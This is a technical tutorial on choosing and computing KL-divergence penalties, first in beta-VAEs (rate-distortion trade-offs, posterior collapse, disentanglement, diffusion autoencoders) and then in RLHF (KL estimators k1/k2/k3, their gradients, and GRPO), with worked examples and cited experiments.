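Both papers report a better trade-off than the beta-VAE's. Chen and colleagues found that at high β, the beta-VAE penalised mutual information so strongly that the codes became less useful, but that removing this penalty from their own objective made no significant difference. The two findings are compatible if the penalty has little effect at weight 1 but is harmful at a much higher weight. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls the role of the mutual information term in separating factors controversial.

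An encoder that returns the prior for every image also achieves a total correlation, TC(z), of zero, but its code carries no information about the image. Kim and Mnih therefore insist on checking the reconstruction error alongside total correlation.

### Rate and distortion

Alemi and colleagues describe the same objective in the language of data compression. The rate R is the average KL from the prior. The distortion D is the average reconstruction loss, −log p(x|z). Training a beta-VAE means minimising D + βR, and the ELBO, averaged over the data, is −(D + R). The two quantities bracket the mutual information:

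H − D ≤ I(x;z) ≤ R,

where H is the entropy of the data, a constant that training can't change. The right-hand inequality follows from the two-part split, since R exceeds I(x;z) by the marginal KL. The left-hand one holds because a decoder can't reconstruct more than the code tells it.

Plotting the lowest distortion a given architecture can achieve at each rate gives a falling curve, and β picks the point where the slope is −β. At the optimum for β = 4, raising the rate slightly would reduce the distortion by 4 nats per extra nat of rate. At higher rates the reduction would be smaller, too small to offset the increase in the β-weighted rate term.

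Alemi and colleagues trained one architecture on handwritten digits at several values of β. The model had a powerful decoder that generated images pixel by pixel, and a learned prior instead of a fixed Gaussian.

| β | Rate R (nats) | Distortion D (nats) | ELBO | What the code keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | Nearly every pixel |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 | The digit and its style |
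| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | The digit's class and stroke width |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | Nothing |

Between the first two rows, 36 extra nats of rate reduce the distortion by 3.3 nats, or about 0.09 per nat, roughly the slope that β = 0.1 should give. More surprisingly, the models in the last two rows have ELBOs only 0.3 nats apart and both generate good new digits, yet one reconstructs a 2 as another recognisable 2, while the other ignores its input and reconstructs an 8 as a 3.

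The ELBO depends only on the sum of rate and distortion, so trading one for the other at par leaves it unchanged. With unlimited networks, the lower limit of the curve is the straight line D = H − R, and every point on it has the same ELBO, −H. The line runs from a code that holds the entire image to an empty code, where the decoder models the data alone. On this line the objective equals H + (β − 1)R. Minimising it gives the full code when β is below 1 and the empty code when β is above 1. When β = 1 all points on the line are equally good, so no value of β selects a particular point in between.

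Alemi and colleagues tested this in a small experiment, using data generated from a hidden binary variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with each observation. A flexible model trained on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution perfectly, at a rate of 0.0002 nats. The same model, trained to minimise D + |R − 0.5|, reproduced the distribution equally well at a rate of 0.4999 nats and recovered the hidden variable. This is good evidence that a target rate can do what β can't, although they knew the right target in advance.

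Real networks have curved frontiers, and the position of the point with slope −1 depends heavily on the architecture. Alemi and colleagues tried twelve architectures on the digits, and at β = 1, at most one kept a compact code for the meaningful features. They recommend reporting R and D separately. Tracing the whole curve normally requires training a new model for each β. In *Multi-Rate VAE*, Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead train a single network that takes β as an input. In one comparison, this took 5,040 seconds, against 38,492 for eight separate runs.

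The curve also depends on how one measures distortion. Many current VAEs add a perceptual loss, which compares images using features from another network, or an adversarial loss, which penalises images that a discriminator can recognise as fake. In *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026) gave such losses a growing share of the reconstruction term while keeping its overall scale fixed. As that share grew, models trained at the same β settled at lower rates. Even at equal rates, squared pixel error concentrated precision in a few coordinates of the code, while the other losses spread it more evenly, so a β tuned for one loss can't be assumed to suit another.

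### When the objective is still a bound

The beta-VAE objective differs from the ELBO by a multiple of the penalty:

L_β = ELBO − (β − 1) KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

For β ≥ 1, L_β is the ELBO minus a non-negative term, (β − 1) times the KL divergence, so it remains a lower bound on log p(x). At β = 4, it is looser than the ELBO by 3 nats for each nat of KL. FactorVAE's objective is also a lower bound, because it subtracts a non-negative term from the ELBO.

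Below β = 1, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on log-probability, because it equals the ELBO plus a positive amount. In the digit experiment, the objective is −4.8 − 0.1 × 156 ≈ −20 for the model trained at β = 0.1 and −80.3 for the model trained at β = 1. Treating these values as bounds would make the first model look far better, although its ELBO is about 80 nats worse. Comparing models trained at different values of β requires computing the unweighted sum D + R for each.

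## Choosing the KL weight in a VAE

One VAE is simple enough to solve by hand for every β. Let each data point be a single number x, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the code z be a single number too. The decoder is linear and returns a Gaussian with mean az and fixed noise variance s² = 0.1. The encoder returns a Gaussian with mean bx and variance v. Training adjusts a, b and v. The average squared error and the rate (the average KL from the standard Gaussian prior) are

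E[(x − az)²] = (1 − ab)² + a²v,

R = ½ (b² + v − 1 − ln v).

Up to a constant, training minimises E[(x − az)²]/(2s²) + βR. Dividing by β leaves the minimum where it is and gives

E[(x − az)²]/(2βs²) + R.

This is the loss of a plain VAE whose decoder has noise variance n = βs² = 0.1β. A plain VAE does best when its encoder returns the exact posterior and its model of x has the same variance as the data. The model's variance is a² + n, so a² = 1 − n, and Bayes' rule then gives b = a and v = n. Substituting these values,

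squared error = (1 − a²)² + a²n = n² + (1 − n)n = n = 0.1β,

rate = ½ (1 − n + n − 1 − ln n) = −½ ln n = ½ ln(10/β).

The formulas hold up to β = 10. There, a = 0, so the decoder's output does not depend on the code, and increasing β further has no effect.

| β | Squared error | Rate (nats) | Variance of generated data, a² + s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.0 |
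| 4 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |

As in the earlier example with a fixed decoder, changing β has the same effect as changing the noise variance, so β = 4 with noise variance 0.1 trains the same networks as β = 1 with noise variance 0.4. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) extends the point to deep VAEs with Gaussian decoders, where training with any β gives the same network updates as training with β = 1 and a suitable noise variance and learning rate.

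The two descriptions differ only when the model generates data. With its nominal noise variance of 0.1, the model trained at β = 4 produces data with variance 0.7, which is too uniform. With a noise variance of 0.4, it produces data with variance 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, matching the original data. A VAE that looks badly fitted at β = 4 may therefore be a well-fitted plain VAE that is assigned the wrong noise variance.

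In the same example, the code stops carrying information once 0.1β reaches the variance of the data, because the encoder then returns the prior for every input. This is called posterior collapse, and it can affect only some coordinates of a code. In a linear VAE with several coordinates, each coordinate corresponds to a principal component, a direction in which the data vary strongly. The model uses a component only if its variance exceeds βs², where s² is the noise variance. If the components have variances 1, 0.3 and 0.05, and the noise variance is again 0.1, the model uses the first two at β = 1, only the first at β = 4, and none at β = 10.

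### Collapse at β = 1

Lucas and colleagues prove that, for a linear VAE, the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the log-likelihood, whereas most earlier papers blamed the KL term for posterior collapse. If the noise variance is fixed too high, the likelihood already favours treating real variation as noise, and the model can get stuck with unused latent coordinates even with an exact encoder.

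They then trained deep VAEs with 200-coordinate codes on handwritten digits, fixing the noise variance at a different value in each set of runs. They counted a coordinate as collapsed if its KL from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs. They also re-tuned the noise variance to each finished model and recomputed the ELBO.

| Fixed noise variance | Collapsed coordinates | Average KL (nats) | ELBO after re-tuning the noise |
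|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 29 | −1,098 |
| 1 | 27% | 125 | −1,018 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 369 | −1,191 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 696 | −2,091 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 756 | −1,745 |

The best row is in the middle, and more than a quarter of its coordinates have collapsed. When the model learned its noise variance along with its other parameters, starting from 1, the ELBO improved slightly to −1,011, with 48% of the coordinates collapsed. A high count of active coordinates is therefore no sign of a good model, and collapsed coordinates are a problem only if the data need more coordinates than the model uses.

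Learning the noise variance is a sensible default for Gaussian decoders, since many public implementations leave it at 1, but it is still necessary to check for collapsed latent coordinates. On photographs of celebrities, between 0 and 55% of the coordinates collapsed depending only on the initial value of the learned variance, a sensitivity that the linear theory doesn't predict.

### Running a sweep

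Before trying any values, check how the code adds up its losses. The formulas for the beta-VAE sum the reconstruction loss over all pixels and the KL over all coordinates, but a lot of code averages one or both. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values. If the code averages the squared error over these, sums the KL and gives it weight 1, then multiplying the whole loss by 12,288/2 recovers the standard form for noise variance 1, and the true β turns out to be 6,144. To train a plain VAE with this code, the weight would have to be about 0.00016. If the code also averages the KL over 32 coordinates, a weight of 1 means β = 192. (Averaging over the batch does no harm, provided both terms do it.)

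Higgins and colleagues suggest comparing β across models after multiplying it by the number of latent coordinates and dividing by the number of input values. Their β of 250 for celebrity photographs becomes 0.65 and their β of 5 for chairs becomes 0.04, which reduces a fifty-fold difference to about seventeen-fold. Some of the remaining difference may come from the decoders, which were Gaussian for the photographs and Bernoulli (one probability per pixel) for the chairs.

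Once the scale is settled, the next step is to train at values of β spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Bae and colleagues use the range from 0.01 to 10 for both images and text. Their multi-rate VAE covers this range in one training run. Each layer multiplies the input to each unit's activation function by a factor that depends on log β, and the rest of the network is the same for every β. Each training step draws a new log β at random from the range and computes the beta-VAE loss at that value. For a linear VAE with two-layer networks, this design can represent the exact optimum at every β. In their image experiments, it increased the number of parameters and the training time by at most 5%.

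A single run also uses only one random seed, so a dip or jump in the curve may be an accident of that seed. For this reason, it is worth retraining separately at the chosen β.

Plotting the unweighted distortion against the rate for each β, preferably on images held out of training, shows how much each extra nat reduces the distortion. In the linear example, lowering β from 4 to 1 adds 0.69 nats and removes 0.3 of the squared error, while lowering it further to 0.1 adds another 1.15 nats and removes only 0.09. The right point depends on whether the model is for compression, generation or feature extraction, so it can't be read off the curve alone. A run that lies clearly above the line through its neighbours has probably got stuck during training, and repeating it with another seed takes less effort than finding out why.

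The next step is to count the active coordinates. Averaging each coordinate's KL over the dataset is quicker than applying the 99% rule of Lucas and colleagues, but the average doesn't show how that KL is distributed across images. A coordinate that matters a great deal for a few images, such as those with hats, can have the same low average as one that does almost nothing for any image. The threshold of 0.01 nats for calling a coordinate active is also arbitrary, so it helps to compare counts at several thresholds.

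Finally, draw codes from the prior and decode them, since good reconstructions don't guarantee good samples.

| What to inspect | β too small | β too large |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructions | Sharp, down to fine detail | Blurred, or unrelated to the input |
| Active coordinates | Nearly all | Few or none |
| Samples from the prior | Unrealistic | Too alike, if the decoder is simple |
| Rate | High, with little gain in distortion per extra nat | Near zero |

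The third row needs its proviso because, with a powerful decoder like the one Alemi and colleagues used, the collapse shows only in the reconstructions and the rate. Fine detail is lost first, so a small but important feature can disappear while the images as a whole still look fine.

### Remedies for collapse

The obvious response is to lower β or the noise variance. Several other methods either keep the final β but change how training reaches it, or replace β with a target rate.

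KL annealing starts with a weight of 0 and raises it to 1 during training, which gives the encoder time to learn a useful code before the penalty takes full effect. Lucas and colleagues found that the code typically collapsed again once the weight reached 1. The linear example suggests why this can happen. The collapsed solution is the optimum at β = 10, so a schedule that ends at 10 can only postpone collapse. Annealing is more likely to help when the optimum uses the code but training fails to find it, for instance because the encoder learns too slowly at the start. If a model that was using the code collapses as the weight rises to its final value, another schedule probably won't help.

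Free bits remove the penalty on small amounts of information by giving each coordinate an allowance, below which its KL term contributes no gradient. In the linear example at β = 10, an allowance of 0.5 nats would lift the rate from 0 to exactly 0.5. The squared error at rate R is e^(−2R), so it would fall from 1 to 0.37. The rate would go no higher because the penalty on any further KL would exceed the gain from lower error. According to Lucas and colleagues, others have reported that free bits make training less stable. They also describe delta-VAEs, which choose the prior and the encoder's family of distributions so that the two can never match exactly and some information always gets through.

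*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) sets a target capacity instead. Training steers the KL towards a chosen number of nats, which is gradually increased. In the linear example, a target of 0.46 nats gives a squared error of 0.4 whatever the noise variance is. This is the main attraction of a target, since a rate in nats means the same thing whether the loss is summed or averaged.

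One can also hit a target by adjusting β automatically. Strano and colleagues do this with an algorithm called GECO, which after each step applies

β ← β [1 + α (R − R*)/R*],

where R is a running average of the rate, R* is the target and α is a small step size. If the rate is above the target, β goes up. They keep β at 1 for a warm-up period, so that the algorithm doesn't react to the first erratic steps, and they restrict it to a safe range afterwards.

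Using a target KL still requires choosing its value. If the target exceeds the amount of information the decoder can use, the model has to reach it by encoding unwanted detail or by producing codes that match the prior badly. A small sweep over targets, with the same checks as before, is a reasonable way to choose one.

### Whether a larger β separates factors

The best-known reason to choose a β above 1 is disentanglement, in which each coordinate of the code follows one factor of variation in the data. Higgins and colleagues tested this on 737,280 black-and-white images, one for each combination of three shapes, 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations.

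Their score is the accuracy of a linear classifier at identifying which factor was fixed when generating pairs of images. If the fixed factor is size, for example, the two images in each pair have the same size and differ at random in everything else. The classifier receives the absolute difference between the two images' codes, averaged over many pairs. If one coordinate tracks size and nothing else, its average difference is close to zero, so the classifier can identify size as the fixed factor.

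At β = 4, the β-VAE scored 99.23% for disentanglement, compared with 61.58% for a plain VAE with the same architecture and 44.14% for an untrained VAE. Principal component analysis, a linear method, scored 84.9%. As β increased, the score rose and then fell, because a code that can no longer hold all the factors has to mix them. Models with more latent coordinates needed a larger β. Higgins and colleagues recommend using this score to choose β if some labels are available, and otherwise looking at how the image changes as one coordinate varies.

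Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, asked whether anyone could rely on such results without labels. They trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The methods included the β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and a capacity schedule like that of Burgess and colleagues. All the models used the same convolutional architecture and ten latent coordinates.

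Locatello and colleagues also prove that the task is impossible in general. The previous section showed that the sum and difference of two independent Gaussian factors match the prior as well as the factors themselves do. The proof extends this beyond Gaussians. For any prior with independent coordinates, there are infinitely many ways to remix the code so that every new coordinate depends on every old one, without changing the distribution of codes or images. No method can distinguish these models using only images. A method can still succeed if its architecture happens to favour the right solution for the data, and the experiments test how often that happens.

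These methods produce disentanglement unreliably. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average across datasets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. In many cases, a model with a good seed and a bad penalty strength scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good strength. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters less than the strength and the seed. Their figures support this for the seed, but strength added only 22 percentage points to the method's 37, so I would not read the study as showing that β matters more than the objective it belongs to.

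They then looked for a way to pick good models without labels. No penalty strength was best across datasets. Neither the reconstruction error, the KL, the ELBO nor the total correlation reliably predicted the disentanglement score. Borrowing settings from a labelled dataset helped only a little:

| Where the chosen setting came from | How often it matched or beat a random model |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score | 80.7% |
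| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% |

A coin toss would give about 50%. The first row shows that the setting matters, but using that result requires labels for the dataset one wants to disentangle.

A stronger penalty generally made the coordinates of sampled codes less dependent on one another, as intended. But most users keep only the encoder's means, and for nearly all the methods the coordinates of these means became more correlated as the penalty grew. A likely reason is that a stronger penalty adds noise to the samples, which masks the dependence between the means without removing it.

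These findings don't contradict the score of 99.23%. Higgins and colleagues showed that a well-disentangled model exists at β = 4 on one synthetic dataset, and Locatello and colleagues showed that one usually can't identify such a model without labels. Locatello and colleagues didn't test inspection by eye, which may well work for shapes and faces. But inspection is a form of supervision, since a person has to recognise the factors, and it is much harder for data that people can't interpret at a glance.

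Later work has mostly confirmed the negative result and looked for the least help needed to overcome it. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) extends the experiments to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reaches the same conclusions. It also finds no support for the assumption that disentangled codes let a later model learn from fewer examples.

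In *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders*, Jacobsen and Duraisamy (2021) trained VAEs on simulated flow through porous material. They found that over-regularised local minima surround the good solutions, which helps to explain why the random seed matters so much. Labelling about 1% of the samples was enough to produce disentangled codes consistently. Learned priors also helped in some cases because, unlike a standard Gaussian, they can favour particular directions. Anyone who needs separate factors would probably do better to label a few hundred examples than to run a finer sweep over β.

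### KL weights in image generators

Latent diffusion models, a common type of image generator, use a VAE-style autoencoder to compress images into codes, then train a diffusion model to generate new codes. Since new codes aren't sampled from the Gaussian prior, the main reason for matching it no longer applies. The KL penalty still sets the scale of the codes. Without it, the encoder could double every code and the decoder could halve it again without changing the reconstruction.

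A very small KL weight is enough to keep the codes in a reasonable range. In the linear example at β = 10⁻⁶, the squared error is 10⁻⁷ and the rate is about 8 nats, yet the codes taken together still have variance 1. Codes for real images won't match the prior this closely, but the autoencoder can be nearly deterministic and still keep its codes in a reasonable range.

The KL weight usually quoted for the latent diffusion autoencoder of Rombach and colleagues (2022) is about 10⁻⁶. The strength of this penalty depends on whether the code sums or averages the reconstruction error over pixels. For a 256 × 256 colour image and a squared error with noise variance 1, a weight of 10⁻⁶ means β = 10⁻⁶ with summing and β ≈ 0.1 with averaging. Copying the weight into another codebase can therefore change the penalty by a factor of almost 100,000. The mix of reconstruction losses also matters. Strano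 and colleagues note that pixel error is typically around 0.01 and perceptual losses around 1, while adversarial losses vary by orders of magnitude during training.

They found the same drop in rate with perceptual and adversarial losses in the type of autoencoder that latent diffusion models use. But they tested only values of β from 0.1 to 5, and the tiny weights in common use lie outside that range, if the scales are comparable. They also didn't train diffusion models on the resulting codes, so they don't show which rate produces the best images.

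Strano and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yao, Yang and Wang in which reconstruction quality and generation quality often conflicted. A code that preserves every detail can be harder for the diffusion model to learn. Strano and colleagues also discuss Sander Dieleman's 2025 distinction between how much information the codes hold, which information they hold, and how the coordinates arrange it. β mainly affects the amount of information, and the rate measures only that amount. The safest way to test a KL weight for an image generator is to train a small diffusion model on the codes from each candidate autoencoder and compare the generated images.

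## RLHF: computing the penalty against a reference model

In a VAE, the reference is a fixed Gaussian and the KL penalty has an exact formula. The reference in RLHF is a trained language model, and training can only estimate the policy's KL divergence from it. Some popular ways of computing this estimate do little or nothing to keep the policy close to the reference.

### What the reference anchors

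Penalising divergence from a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model helps keep the writing fluent, which the reward model may not measure. If a reward model for politeness gives a high score to a long string of thank-yous, the penalty offsets some of that score because the reference model assigns the string a very low probability.

Staying close to the reference also tends to preserve skills that the new reward doesn't measure. Lambert cites experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the forgetting of earlier skills correlated with the forward KL from the original model (R² = 0.96). This correlation doesn't show that a penalty would preserve any particular skill.

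The reference also shows where the reward model is reliable, since the reward model's training data usually come from the reference or from similar models. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) bound the effect of the reward model's errors when the policy moves away from that training distribution. If the prompts stay the same, the error in the policy's average reward is at most C times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, where C² is the average of (π/π_ref)² over responses from the reference. For example, if the policy comes to produce only one kind of response, which made up 1% of the reference's output, C is 10, so an error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 can become an error of 0.5. This worst case requires all the reward model's mistakes to fall on that 1%, which is plausible because training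 favours responses with high scores, including undeserved ones.

The penalty also preserves the reference's faults, because responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference. Suppose the reference gives the wrong date for a battle four times out of five, and the reward model scores the right and wrong dates equally. At every positive β, the optimal policy still gives the wrong date four times out of five. If the reward model scores the right date 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.05 the odds of the right date rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and the policy gives it about 65% of the time. Social biases persist in the same way wherever biased and unbiased responses receive the same reward.

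### One training step

A basic training step goes as follows:

1. The policy generates one or more responses to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores each complete response.
3. The policy and the reference each compute the log-probability of every token in the response. The text already exists, so this takes one forward pass per model, and the reference needs no gradients.
4. The training code subtracts β times the log-ratio from the score.
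5. The optimiser updates the policy to make responses with an above-average penalised reward more likely.

For example, suppose β is 0.05 and the policy answers a prompt twice. The first response scores 1.0 and has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −46 under the reference, so its log-ratio is 6. The second scores 0.8, with log-probabilities of −52 and −53, so its log-ratio is 1. Subtracting β times the log-ratio gives penalised rewards of 1.0 − 0.30 = 0.70 and 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. The update therefore favours the second response, although the first had the higher score.

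The update follows the policy gradient, which for one response is

(R − b) ∇log π(y|x).

Here R is the penalised reward, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and b is a baseline, often the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early RLHF, applies the penalty token by token. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, write the reward at position t as

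r′_t = r_t − β log(π(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)).

The total penalty on the response is unchanged.

### Three estimates of the same number

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training has to estimate the KL from samples. The log-ratio of a sampled response is an unbiased but noisy estimate.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimates that need only the probabilities of the sampled outcome. For an outcome y drawn from the policy, let r = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

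k1 = −log r,
k2 = ½ (log r)²,
k3 = r − 1 − log r.

k1 is the ordinary log-ratio. k2 is never negative, and its average is close to the KL when the two distributions are similar, though it is biased. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. This addition averages to zero, because summing π · (π_ref/π) over all outcomes gives 1, so k3 is unbiased. It is also never negative, since log r is at most r − 1.

Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 under the policy and 0.3 and 0.7 under the reference.

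| Sampled token | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Second | 1.75 | −0.560 | 0.157 | 0.190 |
| Average under the policy | 1 | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.192 |

The true KL is 0.192 nats. The k1 and k3 estimators both average to this value, but a single k3 sample is almost exact, whereas a single k1 sample is off by at least half a nat.

Schulman tested the estimates on pairs of Gaussians with variance 1. With a true KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the error to about 10% of the true value would take 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2%. With a true KL of 0.5 nats, the standard deviation was 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, so k3's advantage mostly disappeared. The bias of k2 grew to 25%.

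k3 can also be much noisier than k1. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, with one other token making up the rest. When the rare token turns up, k1 is −6.2 but k3 is about 493. The true KL is 0.69 nats, and the standard deviation is 0.22 for k1 and 15.6 for k3. A sudden spike in a KL curve computed with k3 may therefore come from a single token.

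The code can also reduce noise by averaging the log-ratio over all possible next tokens at each position, since both models compute probabilities for the entire vocabulary. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) introduces an estimator of this kind, called Rao-Blackwellised. In the two-token example, it would return exactly 0.192 every time. For longer texts, some noise remains because the preceding tokens are still a random sample. The estimator needs the full list of probabilities at each position, while k1, k2 and k3 need only one probability from each model.

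### How a good estimate gives a wrong gradient

For monitoring a run, the only question is how close the estimate comes to the true KL. Training needs the gradient of the KL, and here the estimates behave very differently. Changing the policy changes the value of the estimate for each sampled response, and it also changes how often each response occurs. The gradient of the average of any estimate k therefore has two parts:

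∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π].

If the estimate is a term in the loss, automatic differentiation gives only the first part of the gradient, because it treats the samples as fixed. If the estimate is subtracted from the reward, the policy gradient gives only the second part, because it treats the reward as fixed. A correct gradient needs both parts, unless one of them is zero.

The gradient of k1 for a sampled response is ∇log π, which averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise without restraining the policy, while putting it in the reward gives the correct gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL from the reference, which the paper calls "reverse". Although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, it gives the correct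 gradient when placed in the loss.

The two-token example shows how large the differences can be. The table gives the average gradient of each penalty with respect to the log-odds of the first token, which is more likely under the policy than under the reference. A positive value means that the penalty moves the policy back towards the reference.

| Penalty | Policy at (0.6, 0.4) | Policy at (0.9, 0.1) |
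|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient of the reverse KL | 0.301 | 0.274 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.301 | 0.274 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.301 | 0.274 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.001 | −0.326 |

When the policy is close to the reference, using k3 in the loss gives nearly the correct gradient. Further away, the gradient is more than twice as large as it should be, and most of it comes from the second token, which the policy now samples only one time in ten. A small batch may not contain that token, in which case the gradient is much smaller.

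k3 in the reward is worse. The sign of k1 shows whether the policy overuses a token or underuses it, but k3 is positive in both cases. At (0.6, 0.4) the two tokens incur penalties of 0.193 and 0.190, so neither gains on the other. At (0.9, 0.1) the penalties are 0.43 and 4.05. The larger one falls on the token that the policy already underuses, so training makes it rarer still and drives the policy away from the reference.

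When k3 is used in the loss, its restraint comes entirely from r − 1, the term Schulman added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show this by multiplying that term by a factor λ. The KL estimate remains unbiased for every λ, but its gradient in the loss is λ times that of the forward KL, so setting λ to zero removes the restraint.

A forward KL penalty also has a different optimum, proportional to π_ref/(c − u), where u is the reward and c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example, the reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the reward is 1 for the first outcome and 0 for the others. At β = 0.1, the two unrewarded outcomes have a combined probability of about 0.00005 under the tilted reference and 0.048 under the forward KL optimum, about a thousand times more. The formulas that relate β to the optimal policy therefore don't apply when k3 is in the loss.

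### GRPO and the effect on later tokens

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, made it common to put k3 in the loss. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and compares each reward with the group's average, so it does not need PPO's separate value network. It then subtracts β times k3 for each token directly in the objective. Tang and Munos find KL estimates being differentiated in two public codebases, TRL and open-instruct, and in the pseudocode of several later papers.

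GRPO also reuses each batch for several updates, so after the first update the samples come from an older policy, π_old. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 estimates the KL only when the tokens are drawn from the policy being scored. Zhang and colleagues correct for this mismatch by multiplying k3 by the importance weight w = π/π_old, which GRPO omits.

The weight matters even at the first update, when it equals 1. Its gradient is then ∇log π, so differentiating w · k3 gives

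∇(w · k3) = ∇k3 + k3 ∇log π.

These are the two parts of the correct gradient for a token. In the two-token example, their sums, 0.300 + 0.001 at the first policy and 0.600 − 0.326 at the second, match the correct values. A single factor therefore corrects the sampling mismatch and supplies the missing part of the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method is up to 6 percentage points more accurate on competition mathematics than DAPO, another reinforcement-learning method. Their method also clips the importance weights in a new way and periodically updates the reference model, so the gain can't be attributed to the corrected penalty alone. They treat forward KL as a legitimate design choice, whereas Tang and Munos call its accidental use a bug. Both positions are reasonable as long as whoever sets β knows which divergence it multiplies.

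Correct gradients for each token's own KL do not add up to the full gradient for a response, because an early token affects the KL of everything after it. Suppose the policy and the reference both begin with A or B with equal probability. Their continuations have the same distribution after A, but a KL of 1 nat after B. The total KL is 0.5 nats, and the policy could reduce it by choosing B less often. A penalty that treats each token separately does not encourage this, because the first token's log-ratio is zero. The penalty for each token must therefore include its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. A penalty in the reward does this automatically if each token receives credit for all later rewards.

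Tang and Munos tested how much this matters with Llama 3.1 models on 7,500 mathematics problems. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give correct answers at β = 0.001, using k3 in the loss and using a correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL. In a second experiment, they trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising the KL between them, starting from a much larger divergence. Using k3 in the loss barely reduced the KL, while the correct token-level gradient did reduce it, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster.

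### Four configurations in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, using a checker that compared each final answer with the correct one. Training was on-policy: every response came from the current policy. They set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, sampled five responses per prompt and allowed up to 1,024 tokens per response. They tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and, outside the training domain, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, and averaged the results over three seeds.

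| Configuration | Unbiased gradient for whole responses? | Result in on-policy training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable, with the best test results |
| k1 in the loss | No, zero on average | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | No, a token-level forward KL | Stable, but weaker than k1 in the reward |

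With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more robust and stable at 0.05, although the paper is inconsistent about whether it was stable at 0.1. The stable runs performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient averages to zero.

For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss by a relative average of 19.06% on the science questions and 6.21% on mathematics. Llama's relative gains were larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). Using k1 in the reward therefore helped both models in both subjects, but only the Qwen results support the claim that it mainly helps outside the training domain.

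In a further test on Qwen, Shah and colleagues added the same estimate to both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient. After 150 steps at β = 0.1, k3 in both places did best on the science questions, and k1 in the reward did best on mathematics. Both outperformed k3 in the loss alone. This is good evidence that k3 in the loss alone does worse because part of the gradient is missing, not because of k3 itself.

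The size of the gains is harder to interpret, because k3 in the loss may simply have been a stronger penalty at the same β. Performance fell as β rose, and in the two-token example k3 in the loss pulled harder than the correct gradient once the policy had moved away from the reference. Shah and colleagues found a lower forward KL in the runs with k3 in the loss, though they say this doesn't directly explain the difference in performance. Comparing the configurations at equal KL, as Tang and Munos did, would help to separate the effect of a stronger penalty from that of an incorrect gradient.

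A correct penalty didn't always beat having none. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty did better than all the runs with a penalty at β = 0.1.

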